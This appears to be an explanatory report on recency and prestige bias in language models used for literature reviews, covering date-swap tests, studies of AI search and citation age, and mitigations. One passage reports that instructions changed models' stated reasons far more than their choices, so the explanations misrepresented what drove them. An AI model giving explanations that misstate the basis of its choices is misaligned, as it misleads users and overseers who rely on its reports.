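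Favouring an existing policy differs from favouring an old idea, because a policy in force may be only a week old. Repealing a policy can also disrupt people's plans in a way that changing one's mind about an argument does not. Wynes says that favouring the status quo might be very good in other areas, such as proven medical advice.

The status quo in beliefs is whatever people accept now. For example, people now accept that vitamin deficiency causes beriberi and reject the old theory that a fungus does. A model that favoured established beliefs would resist both discarded theories and new ones. This resembles the first half of chronological snobbery, which is unquestioning acceptance of the beliefs of one's own age.

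The Waterloo result is therefore evidence against the claim that models prefer anything labelled new. It doesn't show whether they prefer newer evidence, because none of the dilemmas compared an old study or argument with a recent one. The same tendency might help explain why Fitch's small Gemma model favoured a recent team update over an older guideline, since the update could look like the team's current practice.

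### One argument under two dates

The most direct test for chronological snobbery would be to put different dates on the same argument, which the court cases, writing tests and policy dilemmas don't do. The arguments would need to be obscure, because a model would recognise one of Hume's whatever date it had. The texts behind *Chronologic* would be a good source. Underwood and colleagues avoided well-known authors, and when they removed obscure names from 60 passages and asked four models to fill them in, the models got none right in 240 attempts.

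The experimenter would rewrite each argument in plain modern English so that its style didn't reveal its age. They would ask the model to rate it, first presenting it as a summary of an argument published in 1920, then changing the year to 2020. A third run without a date would show whether the older date lowered the rating or the newer one raised it.

The model would first restate the premises, so that misreadings could be counted separately. It would then answer two questions, because a date should affect one of them more than the other:

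| Kind of argument | Is it sound today? | Was it reasonable when published? |
|---|---|---|
| No premises about the world | Same answer for both dates | Same answer for both dates |
| Premises still accepted | Same answer for both dates | Depends on the evidence available then |
| A premise since refuted | No, for both dates | More reasonable with the older date |

If a model rated the arguments in the first two rows as less sound when they were labeled 1920, that would be evidence of chronological snobbery. Higher ratings would suggest that it favored the arguments because they were old. The experimenter could also ask the model whether anyone has refuted the argument, and if so who, then check the answer. If the model lowered its rating but couldn't name a real objection, it would be relying on the date.

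Tests that use arguments about history also need to include the sources in the prompt. Otherwise, a later date can be a good reason to trust an argument more, because a historian writing in 2020 may have seen archives that were closed in 1920. Basu's point about the Hindu College would work well, because the prompt could give the dates of the college's founding and Macaulay's memorandum. The model could then check which came first, and the year Basu made the argument would no longer matter.

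## How could a preference about dates change a literature review?

A doctor might ask a model to review all the research on the supplement and hip fractures, rather than choose between two trials. The model could leave out the 1995 trial at several stages of the review, and small disadvantages at each stage can add up.

### One old trial, from search to citation

The model starts by writing search queries. If it adds the current year, as Claude once tended to, or uses a term that researchers adopted after 1995, the search may miss the trial. Even a good query can miss an old article if the search engine hasn't indexed it, or if it exists online only as a scanned image without searchable text. If the search does find the article, a paywall may keep the model from reading it.

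The next step is screening, when the model reads each title and abstract and decides whether the study belongs in the review. The date may not directly affect this decision. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) notes that models can struggle to apply even an explicit date limit if they can't see a paper's metadata.

Old papers can still be at a disadvantage, because databases may lack their abstracts. *SESR-Eval* (2025), a dataset for testing models on screening, leaves out 5,418 studies, 13.6% of the total, because their abstracts were missing. Models can also exclude relevant papers that don't use the expected words. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), they excluded several papers about participation because the abstracts described disengagement or interaction patterns instead. Human reviewers recognised the subject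 and kept them. A model could exclude a 1995 paper for its older vocabulary in the same way, although neither study compared old papers with new ones.

AI tools can wrongly exclude many studies at this stage. *Artificial intelligence for the science of evidence synthesis* reports that they wrongly excluded between 6.4% and 13.0% of 500 randomised trials, again without a breakdown by date. The share of studies missed also varies between reviews. Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, found that several models caught most of the relevant studies among 821 abstracts, but most models missed many of the relevant studies among 7,741 abstracts on another subject.

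If the trial passes screening, the model summarises it alongside the others and chooses what to cite. It might reduce the trial to half a sentence, or cite a later article that mentions the trial instead of the trial itself.

If search, screening, summary and citation each keep the old trial 90% as often as an equally good new one, the old trial reaches the finished review about 66% as often (0.9⁴). These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured all four stages. The calculation also assumes that the losses are independent. The total loss would be smaller if, for example, the search had already removed the scanned articles that a later stage would have dropped.

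A loss of this size could change the review's conclusion. Suppose five older trials found 20% fewer fractures with the supplement, five newer ones found no effect, and all ten are the same size. Averaging them gives a reduction of 10%. If the review includes every newer trial but only 66% of the older ones, the average falls to about 8%. If the older and newer trials agreed, the same loss would only make the average less precise.

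### A test with 102 articles

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on most of these steps. It compared the tools with a published review that Schultz led on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The review covers 102 articles from 1968 to 2023 that use the phrase "Spanish plume".

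The human reviewers had already sorted these articles by how they used the term. Four were *essential*, meaning they were specifically about the plume: a 1968 article that first described the mechanism, a 1986 article that popularised the name, and two later studies of when and how plumes occur. Another 14 were *informative*, meaning the plume was integral to their argument. The other 84 mentioned it in passing.

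Five tools searched for the articles in July and August 2026. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 42 and ChatGPT's Deep Research mode found 40. Gemini's Deep Research mode found 16, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found 15, and Claude's web interface found 7. Together they found 57. They found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward, but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. These figures could be too low, because Gemini reported 19 more articles without naming them.

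The tools also found two of the four articles from before 1995, the essential ones from 1968 and 1986. The only essential article they missed dates from 1998. This pattern resembles the "missing middle" that Mya Poe and Dylan Dryer describe in The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026). They argue that AI-written reviews cite a few founding works and many recent ones, but little in between, because the tools can't get past publishers' paywalls.

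To test the effect of access, the researchers ran the two coding agents again after logging in to a university library:

| Agent | Found, before 2000 | Found, 2020 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, no login | 28% | 59% |
| Codex, with login | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Code, no login | 6% | 33% |
| Claude Code, with login | 39% | 93% |

Codex's gap almost disappeared, so a preference for newer dates is unlikely to have caused it. Claude Code still missed 11 of the 18 articles from before 2000, and the test doesn't show why. Scanned pages may be part of the reason. Articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005 are online only as images. Without controlled library access, the five tools found 2 of its 11 articles from those years, compared with 7 of the 11 from other journals.

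The researchers then gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. All three recognised the 18 essential and informative articles, but they also classed 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial discussions. Each tool then wrote a review on ten themes, giving a source and page for every claim. The instructions told them to give more weight to articles that analysed the plume than to passing mentions. The table shows what they cited:

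| Tool | Essential | Informative | Passing mention | Total | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 4 | 9 | 14 | 27 | 2012 |
| NotebookLM | 4 | 12 | 25 | 41 | 2016 |
| Claude Code | 4 | 14 | 61 | 79 | 2017 |
| All 102 articles | 4 | 14 | 84 | 102 | 2015 |

The tools differed in whether they favored older or newer articles. Codex cited seven of the eight informative articles from before 2020 but only two of the six later ones, so its review was more likely to miss new work. The low median publication year of its citations could be chance, though, since by a rough calculation 27 articles picked at random from the 102 would have a median of 2012 or earlier about one time in five. The newer an article was, the more likely Claude Code was to cite it, but all 23 that it left out were passing mentions, so its review probably lost little.

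An old article can also lose influence while still being cited. All three tools cited the 1968 article, which describes the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Yet one of the AI-written reviews called the plume a warm, moist layer, a mistake that appears in several later articles. All three reviews also exaggerated how much researchers agree, and one described the agreement as "absolute consensus". Two experts, one of them Schultz, scored the reviews without knowing which tool had written each one. They found the reviews largely accurate but with little insight.

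This one set of articles shows that current tools can miss older work because they can't access it, and that tools given the same files can favor different work. It can't show how common either problem is, because each tool did each task once, on one topic, with only four articles from before 1995. Nobody changed the dates on the articles, so the test can't isolate the effect of a date. The writing test also began with the full set of articles, so it doesn't show how articles missed in the search would affect the finished review.

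### How earlier search tools changed what researchers read

Researchers have relied on search software for decades, and its effect on what they cite may suggest what effect AI tools will have. The evidence on search software's effect is mixed.

*Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) used a database of 34 million articles to study what happened to citations as journals put back issues online. References were 5.6 years old on average. For each additional year of issues online, their average age fell by 0.088 years, or about a month. Each additional year of free access was also associated with 14% fewer distinct articles being cited. Evans suggests that people who leaf through printed volumes come across older and less closely related work, while people who search and follow links quickly reach the prevailing opinion.

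In *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Verstak, Acharya and colleagues at Google (2014) calculated that 36% of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28% in 1990. Two thirds of the increase came after 2001, when publishers were digitising old issues and search engines were replacing newest-first lists with rankings by relevance. The researchers conclude that these changes made old articles as easy to find as new ones.

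Both results could be right, because Evans compared each journal or field with itself and allowed for a general trend over time, whereas Verstak and colleagues measured the overall trend. Cited papers could have been getting older for other reasons while online access slowed the change.

Each explanation also has critics. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, found that citations were spreading across more papers, contrary to what Evans's result would suggest. In medicine, 80% of citations went to 24% of papers in 1990 and to 33% in 2005. They acknowledge that they did not test the effect of online access itself. Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and colleagues (2016), in *Back to the past*, used different data to confirm the trend towards older citations, but they also report an objection to Google's explanation, namely that the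 trend began decades before the web.

Martín-Martín and colleagues suggest that the way a search engine ranks papers affects whether researchers use older or newer ones. Google Scholar tends to put highly cited papers first, and these are mostly old, while traditional databases list the newest first. If ranking does have this effect, AI search could push researchers toward older or newer work, depending on how it orders results.

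The most direct evidence on AI search comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 246 million visits to arXiv, a website for preprints. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, the median age of papers people reached through Bing fell by 0.18 years relative to Google. People also opened books 26% more often. In a separate comparison, researchers whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing began citing work 0.38 years younger, relative to researchers whose abstracts did not.

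These changes are small, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused them. People who adopt AI tools may differ from others in ways the study couldn't measure. The data end in June 2024, before deep-research tools appeared. ArXiv opened in 1991, so visits to it provide little evidence about whether people read older papers.

AI could also affect which subjects researchers study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyses 41.3 million natural science papers, comparing those that used AI methods with those that didn't. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics and were associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. But most of this AI was software for analysing data, and the researchers link the narrowing to a concentration on subjects with plenty of data, so the result is weak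 evidence about AI literature searches. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which looks for changes in scientific writing, finds that language models have had only a limited effect on research as a whole.

### Papers that wait decades for recognition

Some papers attract little attention for decades and then become influential. A search that favours either new or highly cited papers could miss them. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for such papers among 22 million that had at least one citation.

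For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its peak year, then measured how far the actual numbers fell below that line:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year *t*, ℓₜ is the height of the line, and the sum runs from publication to the peak. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. If a paper receives no citations for ten years and then 100 in the next, the line rises by 10 a year and the shortfalls are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, which add up to 450. That score would place the paper among the top 1,000.

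The scores formed a continuous range, with no clear boundary between normal papers and late-recognised ones. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a method for simplifying data, had one of the highest scores. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. Statisticians had used the method long before then, so a late burst of citations doesn't always mean that people had neglected the idea.

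For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. A model that searches across fields might therefore help researchers find such papers earlier, provided it doesn't filter them out for being old or little cited. We can't tell from the study how many good papers are still unnoticed, because its method can identify only those that people eventually noticed.

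### The costs of missing old and new work

A team that misses the 1995 fracture trial may repeat it. Repeating a trial can be useful, but a team that doesn't know about the first one can't correct its faults or compare the results. A reviewer may also miss an old objection and present a claim as unchallenged, or credit an idea to someone who restated it rather than the person who had it first.

Overlooking new work leads to outdated conclusions. A review of breast cancer drugs that missed the later evidence on bevacizumab might still recommend it. The harm can be immediate, but specialists are likely to notice the omission because they follow the latest trials. Fewer will have read a trial from 1995, so its absence could go unnoticed for longer.

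These harms are inferences from how reviews work. Researchers have observed AI tools missing old articles and AI users citing slightly newer papers. Nobody has shown that a model's preference for newer dates caused either pattern, or that it has led a published review to a wrong conclusion.

### Feedback into later models

Reviews written with AI become part of the literature, and later models may train on them. If these reviews mention fewer old papers, later models will have fewer chances to learn about those papers and may leave out even more. Al Kalbani and colleagues suggest the first part of this process, that what AI tools can access may influence which papers researchers cite in future.

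Suppose half of all new reviews come from a model that mentions old papers 66% as often as equally good new ones, while human reviewers treat the two equally. Across all the reviews, old papers would appear 83% as often as new ones. If a later model learned only from these reviews and reduced mentions of old papers by the same factor again, it would mention them about 55% as often (0.83 × 0.66). Real training data also include decades of earlier writing, which would make the decline much slower.

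Nobody has measured this feedback, and it could also favour old work. If the preference for highly cited papers that Algaba and colleagues found in GPT-4o carries over into later training data, famous old papers could become more prominent and obscure papers of any age less prominent.

A rapid increase in new papers would also raise the share of recent work in later training data, even if no model preferred newer dates. Some journal editors in applied linguistics and writing studies say submissions have doubled or tripled in a year, according to The Chronicle's essay. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that large numbers of polished but weak papers could bury important ideas.

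## What reduces a model's reliance on dates?

Someone who uses a model to review research can change what the model reads, what the prompt tells it to do, or how the search works. The table compares five such changes.

| Measure | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the dates | The direct effect of the label | The model may not know which of two versions is current |
| Swap the dates and compare the answers | Verdicts that depend on which text has the later date | At least twice as many prompts, some with false dates |
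| Filter sources by an as-of date | Versions from the wrong period | Someone must know the right date, and later corrections disappear |
| Tell the model to ignore dates or justify using them | Part of the effect in some tests, none in others | Few extra words, but a risk of false confidence |
| Search older and newer periods separately | Competition between old and new work in the search results | More searches and more weak papers to screen |

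### Hiding dates

Hiding dates keeps a model from responding to them, and it works well when the model can read both texts and only has to compare their arguments or methods. In the doctor's example, where only the 1995 trial assigned patients at random, hiding the date would change the estimated chance that the 2024 study is right by about four percentage points at most, far less than a strong recency preference would.

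Hiding dates does more harm when one text may have replaced the other. Suppose a model is given two guides to German tenancy law, one requiring a signed letter and the other accepting an email. Without dates, it can't determine which rule applies now, and it may rely on memorised knowledge that is out of date.

Even without dates, the text sometimes shows which version is newer. In the test by Oh and colleagues, the newer Wikipedia page on the hockey player Jordan Harris listed the Columbus Blue Jackets among his former teams, so a careful reader could work out, without seeing either date, that the Boston Bruins came later. The wording of a statute rarely contains such a clue.

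Mentions of old software or dated vocabulary in an abstract can reveal roughly when someone wrote it, which makes the age of an argument harder to hide. *Same Text, Different Filename* suggests scrambling labels before a model judges a text, but warns that wording and rhythm are harder to disguise. It also suggests averaging verdicts from several models and runs. That would reduce biases that differ from model to model, but not a preference for newer dates that all the models share.

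The easiest dates to leave out are those with no bearing on the question. Oh and colleagues showed five open models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with a field giving the date it was downloaded. The date was the same for both versions, so it couldn't favour either one, but accuracy was 3.5 to 15.2 percentage points lower than without the field. The difference was clear in three of the five models. The extra field itself may have caused some of the loss, because accuracy also tended to fall when it contained only the word "unknown".

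A reviewer can get much of the benefit of both hiding and showing dates by working in two stages. The reviewer first hides the dates and asks the model to assess the methods and arguments. The reviewer then restores the dates and asks the model to search for retractions, larger trials and changes in the rules.

### Swapping, filtering and searching by period

Swapping the dates on two texts can detect a model's reliance on them but doesn't prevent it. If the model picks the same text both times, the dates probably didn't determine its choice. If its choice changes, the user can treat the pair as a tie or ask a person to judge it. Swapping doesn't help when the question is which of two laws is in force, because the answer depends on the true dates.

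An as-of-date filter suits questions about a particular day. For questions about German statutes, it produced more correct answers than web search did. Oh and colleagues found a similar benefit on Wikipedia when they asked about the earlier of two dates. They gave the models either both versions of a page or only the latest version that existed on the day in question. Accuracy was 15 to 31 points higher with the single version, reaching between 57% and 72%.

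The filter can also remove information that the reader needs. If someone discovered in 1998 that the 1995 trial had an error, a filter set to 1996 would discard the correction. The filter also doesn't help the doctor decide whether the supplement works, because the as-of date for that question is today and both trials pass.

Searching each period separately helps old papers reach the model. Suppose a search returns 30 papers, 29 of them from after 2010. If the doctor instead asks for ten papers from before 2000, ten from 2000 to 2010 and ten from later years, the 1995 trial is ranked only against other papers from before 2000. The doctor can also search each period using the terms common at the time. Separate searches still won't get past a paywall or find a scanned article that the search engine can't read.

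Equal quotas for each period can also create bias. If there are 50 relevant papers from before 2000 and 1,000 from after 2010, reserving ten places for each period makes an older paper 20 times as likely to be included as a newer one. A reviewer can avoid this by using the periods only to find candidates, then judging every candidate by the same standard.

Developers can also train the search software to prefer documents from the period a question is about, as *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) describes. Without this training, the software tended to return documents on the right subject but from the wrong period. The training makes search more sensitive to dates, which helps with questions about a particular period but doesn't make a model neutral between old and new arguments.

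### Why a fixed rule about dates can backfire

An and colleagues compared several ways of making a reranker use dates. They tested them on questions about facts that had changed, and on ordinary questions where they had given every question and passage a random date. A good reranker should use the dates in the first set and ignore them in the second. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the right passages rank nearer the top:

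| Method | Changed facts | Random dates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 62 | 61 |
| TempRALM, which adds a score for dates | 78 | 40 |
| Further training on both kinds of question | 76 | 62 |
| Optimised instruction | 78 | 61 |

TempRALM greatly improved the ranking when facts had changed, but worsened it by an even larger amount when dates were irrelevant. The optimised instruction gave almost the same improvement without this drawback. The researchers produced it with a program that examined the reranker's mistakes, rewrote the instruction and kept the versions that did best on the two kinds of question.

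The results show that careful wording can help a reranker use dates when they matter, but not that a model will ignore dates when a user tells it to.

### Telling a model to ignore a label

Oh and colleagues tested an instruction of that kind. They gave different versions of a page invented download dates and told five open models not to use the dates to choose between them. A misleading date on the older version still lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 points, compared with 38 to 53 without the instruction, and no model improved by more than about two points. The same dates barely affected GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 even without the instruction, so these results may not apply to leading models.

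Studies of other labels suggest that the effect of a warning depends on the task. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave model judges a made-up score presented as coming from an earlier review. On one summary, low earlier scores reduced GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The reduction was 0.46 points with a warning to disregard these scores and 0.63 with a request for a step-by-step analysis.

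The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 had to sort 219 messages into categories. A wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy by 7.8 points. The warning eliminated that drop and made each call about 6% longer. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), a study of twelve models, found that preferences for particular publishers and journals persisted even when prompts told the models to avoid them.

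Asking a model to justify its use of dates does not reliably reduce its reliance on them either. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, judge models that often mentioned the date were still strongly influenced by it.

A model can also be wrong about whether a source is out of date. Ahmed and colleagues asked two small models to label dated medical claims as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated claims as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 up-to-date ones, so a user who relied on its labels would discard much good evidence. Qwen2.5 7B labelled 86 of the up-to-date claims as current, but labelled 76 of the outdated ones as uncertain.

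### A larger test, with prestige instead of dates

The most detailed test of such instructions on research papers concerns prestige. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 250 computer science questions. For each question, a model read the titles, abstracts and publication details of ten papers and chose the best one.

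The researchers then swapped signs of prestige between well-known and obscure papers, while keeping the titles and abstracts the same. These signs included the journal or conference, the number of citations and the authors' citation records. The swap changed 39% of the models' choices. The experiment, which also tested inflated prestige, produced 17,898 usable responses.

The researchers repeated the test with two instructions. The mild one told the models to judge technical quality and relevance, and not to consider famous authors, institutions or citations. The strong one told them to ignore all signs of prestige, including where a paper had appeared, and to judge only the abstract. The table shows how often swapping the labels changed a choice, and how often the models mentioned prestige in their reasons:

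| | No instruction | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices changed, GPT-5.4 | 21% | 26% | 20% |
| Choices changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 29% | 19% |
| Choices changed, Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 32% | 21% |
| Choices changed, all eight models | 44% | 42% | 31% |
| Reasons mentioning prestige, all eight models | 32% | 13% | 8% |

The strong-instruction figures for the three named models are calculated from their overall averages.

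The mild instruction slightly increased switching in these three models. Their combined increase of 3.9 points is unlikely to be due to chance, although each model's increase alone could be. One possible reason is that the mild instruction didn't mention journals and conferences, which had the strongest influence in a pilot test. The strong instruction did mention them, and it reduced switching in all eight models, though by only about one point for GPT-5.4.

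The instructions changed the models' explanations much more than their choices. The mild instruction cut mentions of prestige by more than half but reduced switching by only about 5%, so someone who read only the explanations would think it had worked.

The 39% figure probably overstates the influence of prestige. The researchers ran the models at their default settings, where the same prompt can produce different answers, and did not measure how often that happened. Only 41% of the changed choices went to a paper with a higher prestige score. But prestige clearly had some effect. When the researchers swapped the labels, the share of choices going to the best-known papers fell from 52% to about 33%, a larger drop than random variation alone would cause.

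The models could also see each paper's publication year. Jinadu and colleagues don't list the year among the details they swapped, so each paper apparently kept its own. Neither instruction mentioned the year either, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models preferred newer papers or whether an instruction could have stopped them. The models did sometimes cite newness as a reason. Words such as "recent" and "latest" made up 14% of the phrases the researchers counted as mentions of authority.

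Instructions about dates could work better or worse than these did. A model told to ignore citations can still rely on a famous journal, but a date is often a single label, which may be easier to ignore. The papers dated only from 2018 to 2026, so the test is weak evidence of how models choose between a paper from 1995 and one from 2024. The three leading models answered without extended reasoning, and extended reasoning reduced the effect of misleading dates in one of the models that Oh and colleagues tested. Some questions require the date, so an instruction to ignore it could make those answers worse.

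### A check with 20 pairs of abstracts

A reader can test a model with 20 pairs of abstracts, each pair from an older and a newer study of the same question. The studies should be obscure enough that the model is unlikely to recognise them, and close enough in age that either date is believable on either abstract.

1. Remove the years, journal names and citation counts from the abstracts. Put the older study first in half of the pairs, and keep the order within each pair the same throughout.
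2. Ask which abstract gives stronger evidence for its conclusion. Don't ask which study to follow today, because the date may be a good reason to prefer one.
3. Run each pair four times: without dates, with the true dates, with the true dates again, and with the dates swapped. This takes 80 prompts.
4. Start a new conversation for each prompt, with web search and memory switched off. Run them all on the same day, since Zahran and colleagues found that a change in the hidden current date can alter a model's answers.

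Suppose the results are:

| Run | Times the model chose the newer study |
|---|---|
| No dates | 11 of 20 |
| True dates | 14 of 20 |
| True dates, repeated | 14 of 20 |
| Swapped dates | 7 of 20 |

The two runs with true dates used identical prompts, so any difference between them is noise. Their totals match, but the individual verdicts may not. If one verdict changed in each direction, the model changes about two verdicts in 20 for reasons unrelated to the dates. Setting a model to always choose the most probable next word may not remove this noise completely. Oh and colleagues used that setting, and accuracy on identical prompts still differed by up to 1.6 points between runs.

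The next step is to compare the first run with true dates and the run with swapped dates, pair by pair. Suppose nine verdicts changed. In eight of those pairs, the model chose whichever abstract had the later date in each run, and in the ninth it chose whichever had the earlier date. The verdict shift is (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points, which matches the fall from 14 choices to 7.

Noise should push verdicts in both directions about equally often. If each of the nine changes were a coin toss, at least eight would favour the later date only about 2% of the time (10/512). Such a result would be fairly good evidence of a recency preference. A five-to-four split would show that the model was unstable but give little sign that it preferred newer dates.

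Comparing the runs with and without the true dates shows how much those dates affect the model's usual answers. In this example, the model chose the newer study 11 times without dates and 14 times with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If it had chosen the newer study 14 times in both runs, hiding the true dates might make little difference, even though the model follows false ones.

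Twenty pairs are enough to detect only a strong preference. A preference that alters one verdict in ten would change only about two of them. Even if five verdicts changed, all five would have to favour the later date for the result to be hard to explain by chance, which would produce that pattern 1 time in 32. Adding new pairs would help more than repeating the same ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues attempted 192,000 evaluations of only 20 texts, and based their margins of error on the variation between texts rather than on the number of evaluations.

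A stricter version presents each pair in both orders and counts a verdict only if the model chooses the same abstract both times. Zahran and colleagues used this rule with a model judge. Using both orders doubles the prompts to 160 but removes verdicts that depend on which abstract comes first.

The same check can test whether an instruction to ignore dates works. The reader adds the instruction to the prompts with true and swapped dates, then sees whether the verdicts shift less. With 20 pairs, a fall from 35 points to 20 could be chance, so a reader who wants to compare instructions needs more pairs.
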